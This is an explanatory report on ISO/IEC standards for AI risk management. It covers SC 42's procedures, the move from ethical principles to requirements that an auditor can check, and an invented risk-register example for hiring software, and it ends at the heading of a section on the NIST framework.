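# ISO/IEC standards for AI risk management and safety, and how technical standards turn principles into practice

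## What ISO/IEC standards are and how they are written, voted on and adopted

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, publish international technical standards. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, guidance or definitions for common use. ISO and IEC standards cover physical products such as shipping containers and electrical plugs, and practices such as how a company protects its information. Since 2017 the two organisations have run a joint committee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42.

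A company that sells software for screening job applicants can declare that the software treats them fairly, but a rejected applicant or an employer thinking of buying the software has little means of testing that claim. Standards offer one way to turn a principle such as fairness into tasks that the company has to carry out and that somebody else can verify. How much of the principle a standard preserves depends partly on procedural details, including the choice of a single verb.

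### National bodies and SC 42

The members of ISO are national standards bodies, one per country. Companies and states cannot join directly, although many members are part of their country's government or hold a mandate from it, according to ISO's guidance for members. China's member, for example, is a state agency. Other members are private, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a non-profit organisation. IEC has a parallel set of national committees. In a joint committee, each country has one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and IEC.

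SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology. The two organizations work jointly to avoid duplicated and conflicting standards, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). All their committees follow the procedure in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), whose 21st edition took effect on 5 October 2026. Under these rules, a national body chooses its status in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on drafts and contribute to meetings, and can lose its status if it does neither. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. Companies take part below committee level, through the experts whom national bodies nominate to the working groups that draft the text. Who can afford to send these experts is now disputed.

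The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) lists 65 national bodies in the committee, 40 of them P-members, though a later page gives the number of P-members as 45. More than a third of the national bodies are from developing countries. Over 800 experts work on the committee's projects, and about 250 people attend its plenary meetings. ANSI runs the secretariat. Wael Diab has chaired the committee since it began, and his term runs until the end of 2027. Five working groups cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods. In November 2024 their convenors came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Joint groups with other committees handle subjects that SC 42 cannot cover alone, such as software testing and functional safety.

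Outside organisations can take part without a vote. ISO's liaison list for SC 42 includes the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. All four have the grade of liaison that lets them comment on drafts, appoint experts and propose new projects. In mid-2026 the ISO website listed 43 published SC 42 documents, up from 32 in September 2024, and 49 projects under development.

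### Kinds of document, and the verbs in them

Three kinds of document make up nearly all of that catalogue.

| Document | What it can contain | Vote for publication | Example from SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Requirements, guidance or both | Two thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems |
| Technical specification (TS) | The same, usually on a subject still under development | Two thirds of P-member votes in favour | ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in machine learning |
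| Technical report (TR) | Information only | Simple majority of P-member votes | ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems |

If a draft international standard does not win enough votes, the committee may publish it as a technical specification instead. Two technical specifications with competing technical solutions can exist side by side.

An international standard may set requirements that an organization can be checked against, or it may only give guidance. The public abstracts on iTeh's sales page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* include examples of both. The abstract of ISO/IEC 42001 begins with requirements for an AI management system, while the abstract of ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, mentions only guidance. Both are full international standards, but of the two, a certification body can certify a company only against ISO/IEC 42001.

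In Part 2 of their Directives, ISO and IEC define the verbs that separate a standard's requirements from its other statements. "Shall" marks a requirement. Anyone claiming to conform to the standard has to meet it, and an auditor can find that an organisation does not conform only on the basis of a "shall" statement. "Should" marks a recommendation. "May" gives permission, as in "the organization may use an outside laboratory". "Can" states a possibility, as in "training data can under-represent older applicants".

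Here is an invented sentence for the applicant-screening company, in two versions:

- Before each release, the organization *should* compare the rates at which the software selects applicants from different groups.
- Before each release, the organization *shall* compare the rates at which the software selects applicants from different groups.

Suppose the company has made four releases but compared selection rates for only one. Under the "should" version, an auditor might remark on the gap, but the company could answer that it had considered the advice and decided against it, and it would not have to do anything more. Under the "shall" version, the auditor would ask for four sets of results. The three missing sets would be a nonconformity (an unmet requirement), which the company would have to correct to obtain or keep its certificate.

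Even the stronger sentence does not define the groups or limit the difference between them. A company could find that its software selects men at twice the rate of women, file the result, release the product and still meet the requirement. To prevent that, the drafters would need to add a second "shall" that sets a limit or at least requires the company to set one.

A management system is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to set and pursue its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for such a system. Under the Directives, a management system standard "shall not include" performance levels, test methods or specifications for the organisation's products, so its drafters cannot set a limit on selection rates. The Directives also call for these standards to suit organisations of every size, sector and culture, and a single limit would probably not suit a hospital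 and a bank equally well. The limit therefore has to come from the organisation or the law it works under.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001 took a little over four years from first discussion to publication. In October 2019, SC 42 set up an advisory group on a possible management system standard. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 approved a justification study, an extra step for standards of this kind, in April 2020 and the project plan in October 2020. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. An earlier edition of the Directives applied then, but the stages and their order were much the same as they are now. A new standard goes through the following steps.

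1. **Proposal.** A national body, another committee or certain liaison organisations can propose a project. P-members vote on it for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal needs two thirds of the votes and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five P-members who support it and nominate experts.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write the text in a working group until they agree on a version for the full committee.
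3. **Committee draft (CD).** P-members and O-members comment for at least eight weeks, and the committee has to respond to every comment. There may be several rounds.
4. **Enquiry draft (DIS, for draft international standard).** All national bodies, including those outside the committee, may vote during a period of 12 weeks.
5. **Final draft (FDIS).** National bodies vote once more, yes or no, for six weeks. Technical changes are no longer possible. A draft that passed the enquiry and needs no technical changes skips this step.
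6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish within six weeks of a successful vote.

Most of the bargaining over wording takes place before the enquiry vote, when committees decide by consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but does not have to succeed. This gives the chair, who has no vote, a fair amount of discretion at this stage, although a dissatisfied party can appeal.

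A draft passes the enquiry stage if at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose 40 P-members return a ballot, with 25 voting yes, 11 voting no and four abstaining. Ten other national bodies also vote, eight yes and two no. Among P-members, the draft has 25 of 36 votes, or 69 per cent, which is enough. But 13 of all 46 votes, or 28 per cent, are negative, so the draft fails. If two of the P-members voting no gave no technical reasons, their votes are not counted. The P-member share then rises to 25 of 34, or 74 per cent, and the negative votes fall to 11 of 44, or exactly a quarter, so the draft passes.

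The limit of one quarter negative votes is usually harder to satisfy than the two-thirds rule. If only P-members vote, a draft with two thirds in favour has a third against and fails, so it needs three quarters in favour to pass. The two-thirds rule matters when many countries outside the committee vote yes, because it stops them from carrying a text that too few P-members support.

ISO (2026) announced in a circular to its members that a single time limit would replace the 18-, 24- and 36-month development tracks from October 2026. Many descriptions of the process still refer to the old tracks. A project now has 36 months to reach the final approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an international standard, and the central office cancels projects that miss the deadline. The ballots and the comment period alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths.

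ISO and IEC have until now reviewed their published standards at regular intervals. From May 2027, each document will instead have a stability date, the year until which users can expect no change. For a first edition, this is at most five years away. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the document, and each confirmation can last up to 12 years. A revision can also turn a technical specification into a full international standard. For example, SC 42 published a technical specification in 2022 for measuring how well machine learning systems classify things, and by mid-2026 a broader successor, intended as a full international standard, had reached the enquiry stage.

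### Voluntary use, national adoption and the link to Europe

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless something else, such as a contract or a law, requires their use. An employer buying screening software can write ISO/IEC 42001 into the contract, and a public purchaser can make certification a condition of bidding. A legislature can refer to standards in a law, as the European Union has done with its AI Act. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade adds some pressure by requiring governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.

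National bodies may adopt an ISO or IEC standard and publish it as their own, but they don't have to. The British Standards Institution, for example, sells ISO/IEC 42001 as BS ISO/IEC 42001. Adoption changes only the cover and perhaps the language, and using the standard remains voluntary. In contrast, members of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, must adopt every European standard and withdraw conflicting national standards.

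The Vienna Agreement on technical cooperation between ISO and CEN allows one side to lead a project while both vote on the same draft, so that a single text can become both an international and a European standard. IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, in October 2021, and a year later it set up a group to look for projects that the two committees could develop together. Cooperation is not automatic, and JTC 21 can also write its own text where an international standard does not fit European law.

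### What a certificate covers

Standards can apply to an organisation, a process or a product. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while ISO/IEC 5338 describes the steps in an AI system's life, from development to retirement. A product standard for the screening software might set a maximum error rate or a required test result. These types are easy to confuse in a sales brochure, but a good management system doesn't guarantee a good product and isn't always needed to make one.

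Conformity assessment means showing that an organisation, process or product meets stated requirements. A company can assess itself, or a customer can do it. In certification, an independent body does the assessment and confirms the result in writing. ISO does not certify anyone. Certification is done by separate organisations, many of them commercial. Because their clients pay them, these bodies need to be checked too, usually through accreditation. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, formally recognises that a certification body is competent to certify. SC 42 has written a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, that sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. According to its abstract on iTeh, accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criteria.

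If an accredited body certified the screening company to ISO/IEC 42001, an employer would know that independent auditors had examined how the company manages its AI work and found that it met the standard's requirements. The certificate would not cover how the software treats any particular applicant, or even how it treats women and men on average.

An employer who wanted to see those requirements would have to buy them, because ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards and sell most of the texts. Some are free, and in April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free as well. Public discussion of AI standards therefore relies largely on abstracts, free previews, drafts and descriptions by scholars who have read the full documents. These sources are usually good enough to establish what a standard is about, but they are less reliable on exact wording,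 since a paraphrase can easily turn a "should" into a "must".

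## 2016 to 2020: Ethical principles without requirements, and the founding of the AI committee

Between 2016 and 2020, companies, governments and campaign groups published many sets of ethical principles for AI. Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard study of these documents, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020) that in early 2018 a new set seemed to come out every other day. Many used the same vocabulary, and researchers began to check how closely the principles agreed.

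### Agreement on words

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 AI ethics documents, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers grouped the contents under 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and solidarity appeared in only six. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) covered 36 prominent documents and grouped their contents into eight themes. All 36 included fairness and non-discrimination.

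These words had quite different meanings in different documents. Jobin and colleagues' category "justice and fairness" included passages about biased data, equal access to AI, the right to appeal against a decision, and the labour market. Private companies wrote about fairness or bias much more often than about discrimination, which has a legal definition in many countries. Data protection offices tended to favour audits. The documents also differed on why a principle mattered and whom it applied to, and left open what to do when two principles conflict.

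The review probably overstates how global the agreement was. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), Jobin and colleagues included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Their list has no documents from China or from any individual African or South American country, which may partly reflect the languages they could search.

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 36 mostly rich countries, adopted five principles for AI and five recommendations to policymakers. Six other countries also adopted them. Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, called this the first international agreement of its kind. Three days later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by a Chinese ministry, released 15 principles that Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to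 How*, found remarkably similar. The OECD described its text as an intergovernmental standard, but the text contained no requirements that an auditor could check.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Several reviewers noticed that the AI principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. The resemblance seemed encouraging because those principles have shaped how doctors train and work. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the resemblance was misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

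One is a common aim, since doctors and patients both want the patient to be well. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI companies owe that kind of duty to their shareholders. With applicant-screening software, for example, the employer pays and the applicant has no contact with the developer. Mittelstadt concedes that hospitals also have budgets and that private companies develop many treatments, but points out that strict regulation protects patients from the effects of these financial pressures.

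Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and later failures led to stricter rules, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947 after Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Belmont Report of 1978 after the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer does. They may also never learn how their design decisions affected people.

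The third difference is that AI developers have no proven methods for turning principles into practice. In medicine, ethics committees, professional boards and decades of precedent turn principles into rules that doctors can apply to patients. Mittelstadt adds that each step from a principle to a practical requirement involves a new value judgement, so wide agreement on the principle does not justify the requirement. For example, two people who sincerely support fairness can want incompatible things from the same software.

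Finally, a doctor can lose the licence to practise for misconduct, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

The four premises are not equally strong. Medicine acquired much of its ethical framework after scandals, so AI development may lack such a history more because it is young than because of its nature. The point about sanctions is weaker for hiring than for many other uses, since employers in many countries were already liable for discrimination in 2019, whatever software they used. But an applicant who never learns why the software rejected them will find it hard to use that law. The lack of a common aim looks like the most lasting problem, because a standard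 can supply methods and certification can supply some accountability, but neither makes the applicant the developer's client.

The argument about value judgements would apply to doctors as well, so it does not really need the comparison with medicine. It matters most for standards, because drafters who turn "fair" into a requirement must choose what it means, and they cannot defend their choice by pointing to the word's popularity.

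### Tools that developers could use

Morley and colleagues asked whether developers had the means to apply the principles. They made a grid of five principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability) and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring after release. They searched for published tools and methods to fill its 35 cells, and reviewed 425 sources from more than 1,000 search results.

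The tools were concentrated in a few areas. The largest selection was for explaining a model's output during testing, probably because explanation looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. Nearly all the tools for beneficence were for early planning, and very few tools covered deployment. Most came with little guidance on how to use them, and those with open-source code were often poorly documented and required a high level of skill. The search excluded tools made for a single industry and could not find companies' private tools, so more existed than it counted. But an interview study of five companies, which the researchers cite, suggests that few tools reached developers. The developers knew that ethics might matter, but their employers had given them no tools for it.

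To fill the grid, Morley and colleagues first had to translate each principle into more concrete requirements, adapted from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. One requirement under justice is "avoidance of unfair bias". This is more specific than "justice", but a developer still has to know which biases are unfair.

### Seven links from a principle to a decision

A complete translation has to run from the principle to an objective, then to a property of the system, a measure of that property, a threshold, evidence, and finally a decision that depends on the result.

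Suppose the company's screening software scores each application and recommends the highest scorers for interview. The company has adopted the principle that the software should be fair. Here are two invented examples of how to complete the chain.

| Link | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The software should be fair | The software should be fair |
| Objective | Women and men who apply have the same chance of an interview | Women and men who are qualified have the same chance of an interview |
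| System property | It recommends similar shares of both groups | It overlooks qualified women no more often than qualified men |
| Measure | Difference between the two recommendation rates | Difference between the shares of qualified applicants it overlooks |
| Threshold | Five percentage points at most | Two percentage points at most |
| Evidence | The company's own test on last year's applications | An outside laboratory's test on applications that recruiters have also graded |
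| Decision | The company delays the release if the software fails | The employer stops using the software until the company has fixed it |

Both versions are reasonable readings of "fair", but the same software can pass one and fail the other, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

The choice of objective also determines who is compared with whom. Both versions cover only sex, and a company that adds age, ethnicity and disability has a much larger task. In version B, somebody has to define "qualified". If the company uses recruiters' past judgements, any prejudice in them becomes part of the test. There is a large technical literature on choosing a measure, but no statistical method can set the threshold. Choosing five percentage points means judging how much inequality to tolerate and what to give up to reduce it.

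A small sample can make the evidence unreliable. If last year's file contains 400 applications, 20 of them from people over 55, one changed recommendation moves the rate for that group by five points, which would use up the whole margin in version A. The company also needs to know applicants' age and sex to run the test, and some will have preferred not to give this information. Jobin and colleagues noted this kind of conflict between the demand for more diverse data and the demand that people control their own data.

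Without the last link, the other six have no effect on any applicant. A company can measure carefully, miss its threshold and release the software anyway, unless somebody has the authority and the duty to stop it.

### The founding of SC 42

ISO and IEC set up their AI committee while most of these documents were appearing. In October 2017 JTC 1 met in Vladivostok and voted unanimously to create SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* lists the 18 national bodies that approved the resolution, including those of China, India, Russia, South Africa and the United States. In *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ANSI then invited American specialists to join. SC 42 was to run JTC 1's AI programme and advise other ISO and IEC committees whose products use AI.

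The committee first met in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. Delegates added societal concerns to the programme in response to comments on the proposal from the board that oversees ISO's technical work. ISO and IEC completed the ratification that May, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee also took over JTC 1's existing projects on big data. By January 2019 it had 22 participating and 11 observing members, according to a presentation by its chair (Diab, 2019).

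In early 2019 SC 42 was drafting two AI standards, one on concepts and terminology and one on the parts of a machine learning system. Its working group on trustworthiness, which covered the subjects closest to the ethical principles, was writing three technical reports, one each on bias, the robustness of neural networks, and trustworthiness in general. Technical reports cannot set requirements, so none of the three could require anything of the screening company.

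Beginning with vocabulary made sense, since nobody can check a requirement for "AI systems" without knowing which systems it covers. But progress was slow for the field. On 18 December 2020, three years after SC 42 was founded, ISO listed six published documents from the committee and 22 in development, with 31 participating and 16 observing members. Most of the six published documents dealt with big data, and none set requirements for how an AI system should treat people.

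### IEEE 7000, a route that starts with stakeholders

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, including the one for Wi-Fi, took on ethics more directly. In 2016 it began a series of projects, numbered from P7000 upwards, on topics including transparency, algorithmic bias, employers' use of staff data and systems that fail safely. The first became IEEE 7000, published in 2021, which sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system.

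A project team that follows IEEE 7000 begins by describing how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, what they value and what they fear from the system, using questions drawn from several ethical traditions. The team ranks the values, derives requirements from those it prioritizes, and treats threats to those values as design risks. It keeps a record that others can inspect.

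For the screening software, this might produce requirements that neither version in the table contains. Applicants might care most about correcting a misread qualification before the software scores them, or about reaching a person who can overturn a rejection. The team could build and test both. This route therefore handles the early links of the chain better than a list of principles does, and it lets the team trace each requirement back to a concern that someone stated.

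However, the company still decides whom to invite and how to rank what they say. Mittelstadt had already raised a similar problem with earlier value-based design methods, which bring stakeholders and ethical questions into a project but do not ensure that the finished product reflects any particular value. These methods also cost money, and researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is lower. ISO and IEC nevertheless adopted the IEEE text in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

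### Cihon's case for standards as a safety tool

While the first drafts were under way, Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that international standards could spread safe practices among AI developers worldwide. Countries competing for AI investment might loosen their rules, and no global regulator existed to stop them. Cihon acknowledged that such races to the bottom are rarer than people assume, but thought the stakes in AI made one more likely. ISO, IEC and IEEE already had experience bringing experts to agreement, and regulators, public purchasers and multinational customers could then press companies to comply with the resulting standards.

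The argument depends on what a company gains by following a standard. A manufacturer that ignores the Wi-Fi standard mostly harms itself, because its devices will not connect to anyone else's. But a company that ignores a pollution standard saves money while its neighbours suffer the harm, so somebody has to reward or enforce compliance. Many AI safety standards would be like pollution standards in this respect. Cihon's main precedent was ISO 14001, on environmental management, which had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, even though the whole process could cost more than $100,000 per facility. These figures show that companies will pay for a certificate when customers or regulators value it, but they do not measure how much pollution fell. Cihon accepted that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems.

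Cihon expected SC 42 to have more influence than IEEE in the long run, although IEEE's AI work was further along. Governments had written ISO standards into regulation, but Cihon could find no such mandates for IEEE standards. States also had more say in ISO and IEC than in IEEE, and their involvement had helped with enforcement in the past.

Market pressure works on things that companies buy and sell, so a standard for safety in basic research was unlikely to appear without a deliberate effort by researchers. The World Trade Organization's rules would not help with research either, because they apply only to products and the processes for making them. The leading AI laboratories were largely missing from the standards work. Only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none of the laboratories sat on the British one.

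Cihon judged that SC 42 was mainly writing standards to make markets work better, while IEEE was addressing ethical concerns, and that neither might cover safety in AI research. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still described the field in much the same way, but it relied on Cihon's paper, which was written more than four years before ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

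## 2020 to 2023: A shared vocabulary and guidance on managing AI risk

ISO/IEC TR 24028, the first of SC 42's three technical reports on trustworthiness, came out in 2020. It surveys what can go wrong with AI systems and what engineers can do about it, but does not specify levels of trustworthiness. The screening company could learn from it how its software might fail applicants, but not how reliable the software should be. Before the committee could write requirements for reliability, it needed agreed terms for the software, the people who run it and the people it ranks.

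### Who counts as a stakeholder

The technical report defines an AI user as any individual or group that interacts with a system. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, adopted this definition for a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks. In hiring, a recruiter who reads the system's scores is clearly a user. An applicant who only sends a CV to the employer probably is not, so a rule protecting "users" might not cover applicants, even though they have the most to lose.

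The fuller vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It has separate terms for those who produce, provide and buy AI systems, and it calls people such as the applicants "AI subjects". Its definition of a stakeholder is broader and, according to Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, covers people and organisations that influence a decision, are affected by it or believe they are. The standard defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way".

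If a rejected applicant complains, a hiring software company that uses the ISO vocabulary can't reply that it answers only to the employers who pay for the software. The applicant is a stakeholder, even if she is wrong about why she was turned down, and her expectations are part of what "trustworthy" means. The company also can't show that the software is trustworthy by pointing to recruiters who like it, because somebody has to be able to verify that it meets expectations.

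The definitions give no rule for cases where employers expect speed and applicants expect a careful reading. The definition of transparency has a similar gap. It refers to "appropriate" information for "relevant" stakeholders, and the company and the applicant may well disagree about what is appropriate and who is relevant. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) cites a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723, under which the characteristics that make a system trustworthy vary with the technology, the data and the sector.

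Golpayegani and colleagues found that the terms in ISO/IEC 22989 and the EU AI Act overlap but are not always defined the same way. For example, ISO distinguishes AI producers, such as developers, from AI providers, which supply platforms, products or services. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If a contract says that "the provider shall test for bias", the job could fall to a reseller under ISO's definition and to the developer under the Act's. Naming the vocabulary in the contract would help the parties avoid this ambiguity. They may also need to check the edition, since ISO lists two amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 in development.

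### What boards decide

ISO/IEC 38507, also from 2022, gives guidance to governing bodies, such as boards of directors, on their organisation's use of AI. A governing body sets the organisation's objectives and its risk appetite, meaning the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. It then delegates to managers the work of identifying, assessing and treating risks.

AI can disturb this arrangement whether an organisation develops, buys or uses a system. The guidance therefore covers new opportunities, possible changes to the risk appetite and new policies for responsible use. For example, an employer's board might decide whether software may reject job applicants whose forms nobody has read before the personnel department signs a contract, because otherwise the outcome may depend on the software's default settings.

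### ISO/IEC 23894 as a supplement to ISO 31000

Managers who receive this task can turn to ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023). It is hard to use without ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, last revised in 2018. The clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 follow the order of ISO 31000 and add advice on AI only in some places. Three of the eight principles in ISO 31000 receive no additions, and the clause on integrating risk management into the organisation is one sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000.

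The additions are mostly practical. An assessment can go out of date quickly because some AI systems keep learning after release and laws on AI change often. Past data may also be scarce. Developers should track how others use their systems, but contracts or intellectual property can prevent this. The screening company, for example, may never learn which applicants its customers hired. The guidance advises developers to include such restrictions in their risk management. Organisations should also look at how their systems interact with existing social patterns, including those in employment.

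In the slides *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894*, Deussen (2022) describes the guidance as covering risks to the organisation, including effects on individuals, society and the environment. Deussen edited the standard and wrote the slides as Microsoft's national standards officer for Germany.

### One risk, from context to record

Organisations commonly record the risks they identify in a risk register. The following entry is invented. The screening software ranks applicants for shop manager jobs, and a tester has noticed that it gives low scores to people who have spent a year or more out of work, many of them mothers.

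| Step | What the guidance covers | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and context | Objectives, responsibilities, resources, laws, contracts and stakeholders | Version 4, for retail chains. Discrimination law applies. The ranking affects applicants, recruiters and employers |
| Criteria | How to define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how to determine the level of risk | Compare the shares of qualified applicants that the software overlooks. A gap above ten percentage points: no release. Above five and up to ten: more controls first. Five or less: acceptable |
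| Identification | Assets and their value, risk sources, events, existing controls and consequences | Source: past hiring decisions in the training data. Event: a qualified applicant with a career break scores too low for an interview. Existing control: recruiters read one rejected application in 50. Consequences: lost interviews and legal claims |
| Analysis | How serious the consequences are, and how likely | Among 1,000 qualified test applicants, the software overlooks 30 of the 100 with a career break (30 per cent) and 162 of the other 900 (18 per cent) |
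| Evaluation | Comparison of the results with the criteria | The gap is 12 points, so the company stops the release |
| Treatment | Choosing options, then planning and carrying them out | The company retrains the software without data on employment gaps. In a second test it overlooks 21 of the 100, and still 18 per cent of the others. The head of product accepts the remaining gap of three points |
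| Monitoring and review | Whether the risk management still works, and what to improve | Repeat the test every quarter and after any retraining. Reopen the entry if the gap exceeds five points |
| Recording and reporting | What to record and what to report | Risk owner, dates, software version, test data, and who accepted the remaining risk |

If 1,000 qualified people with a career break apply each year, the first version of the software would give interviews to about 120 fewer of them than if they were selected at the other group's rate. With the second version, the shortfall would be about 30. Those 30 lost interviews are the residual risk, the risk left after the company has applied its controls.

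Communication and consultation run alongside all the other steps. According to the guidance, stakeholders can help define fairness criteria and identify what counts as bias. People returning to work might object that the test relies on recruiters to say who is qualified, and that these recruiters may mark down career breaks themselves. That would be a good reason to redo the analysis. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that a register should record the scope, assumptions and methods behind each risk, and every later change, so that an auditor can trace how the entry came about.

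For risk identification, Deussen's slides list the assets of individuals and society as well as those of the organisation. A risk register can therefore include a job applicant's chance of being hired as well as the company's reputation. The slides also list seven options for treating a risk. An organisation can avoid the risk by stopping the activity, remove its source, change its likelihood or change its consequences. It can also share the risk through contracts or insurance, retain it by informed decision, or take on more of it to pursue an opportunity.

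These options affect the applicant very differently. Retraining the software removes a source of the risk, and a right to have a person review each rejection would reduce the consequences. Insurance against discrimination claims protects only the company, since the same 120 people still miss their interviews. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues, who write about safety, don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation.

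Three annexes supplement the process. Annex A covers objectives that an organisation might have for its AI systems, and Annex B covers sources of risk. Deussen's summary of the final draft has 11 objectives:

- fairness, safety, security and privacy
- robustness, maintainability, and transparency and explainability
- accountability, AI expertise, environmental impact, and the availability and quality of data

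It lists seven sources of risk, including the level of automation, the complexity of the environment, hardware problems and problems with machine learning. The lists are useful prompts for a team that would otherwise think only about accuracy. In the example, "fairness" from the first list and "machine learning issues" from the second would lead the team to look at the training data.

Annex C gives an example of how the risk process fits an AI system's life cycle. In ISO/IEC 22989, that cycle runs from inception through design, testing, deployment and monitoring to retirement, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. It would make sense for the screening company to set the criteria at inception, before test results give anyone a reason to move the limit.

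### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are usually those of the organisation. Product safety uses a narrower definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces many standards on device and product risks to this guide. According to a note in ISO/IEC 23894, the difference between the two definitions often causes confusion.

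The first version of the screening software can be low risk under one definition and high risk under the other. Suppose the company's objectives are to increase its annual revenue of €20 million and to keep its customers. Most of the 120 people never learn why they missed an interview, but two of them sue, costing the company €20,000 each. The expected loss is €40,000 a year, or 0.2 per cent of revenue, so a manager could reasonably rate the risk as low. Under the Guide 51 definition, the harm is almost certain to occur, affects 120 people a year, and leaves some of them without work for months. That is a high risk by most standards, regardless of the company's revenue.

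The readings can also differ in the other direction. If the software crashes on the day a large customer decides whether to renew its contract, the company may lose a tenth of its income, while applicants face a delay at worst.

Golpayegani and colleagues cite earlier criticism that ISO and IEC documents focus on the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's definition of risk matches that of Guide 51, and *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) suggests that the guide also inspired the Act's risk management process. The criticism is fair to the definition in ISO 31000 but a little too harsh on ISO/IEC 23894, which does bring individuals into the analysis. A company that adopts fairness as an objective, as Annex A suggests, would count the lost interviews as a failure in their own right. But the company chooses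 its objectives, and one that leaves fairness out can follow the rest of the process and still rate the risk as "low".

Deussen conjectured that risk management processes are comparable even when their scope and focus differ. The register entry partly supports this, because the steps would be much the same under either definition, but the result of the evaluation depends on whose losses are counted.

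Even the Guide 51 definition leaves room for argument over probability. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability depends on which event is chosen. If the software ranks 50,000 applications a year, the chance that any one of them leads to a lost interview of this kind is about one in 400. The chance of at least one such case in the year is practically 100 per cent. Both figures describe the same software, so a company could make its risk register look more reassuring by entering the first.

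The same paper raises the question of what to do when the estimate is uncertain. The company's first test included only 100 qualified people with a career break, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about three to 21 points. A cautious assessor would use the upper figure and stop the release, while one who wanted to avoid unnecessary controls could use the lower figure and call the risk acceptable. The second test has the same weakness, and its upper figure of about 11 points would still block the release under the company's criteria.

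### The NIST framework

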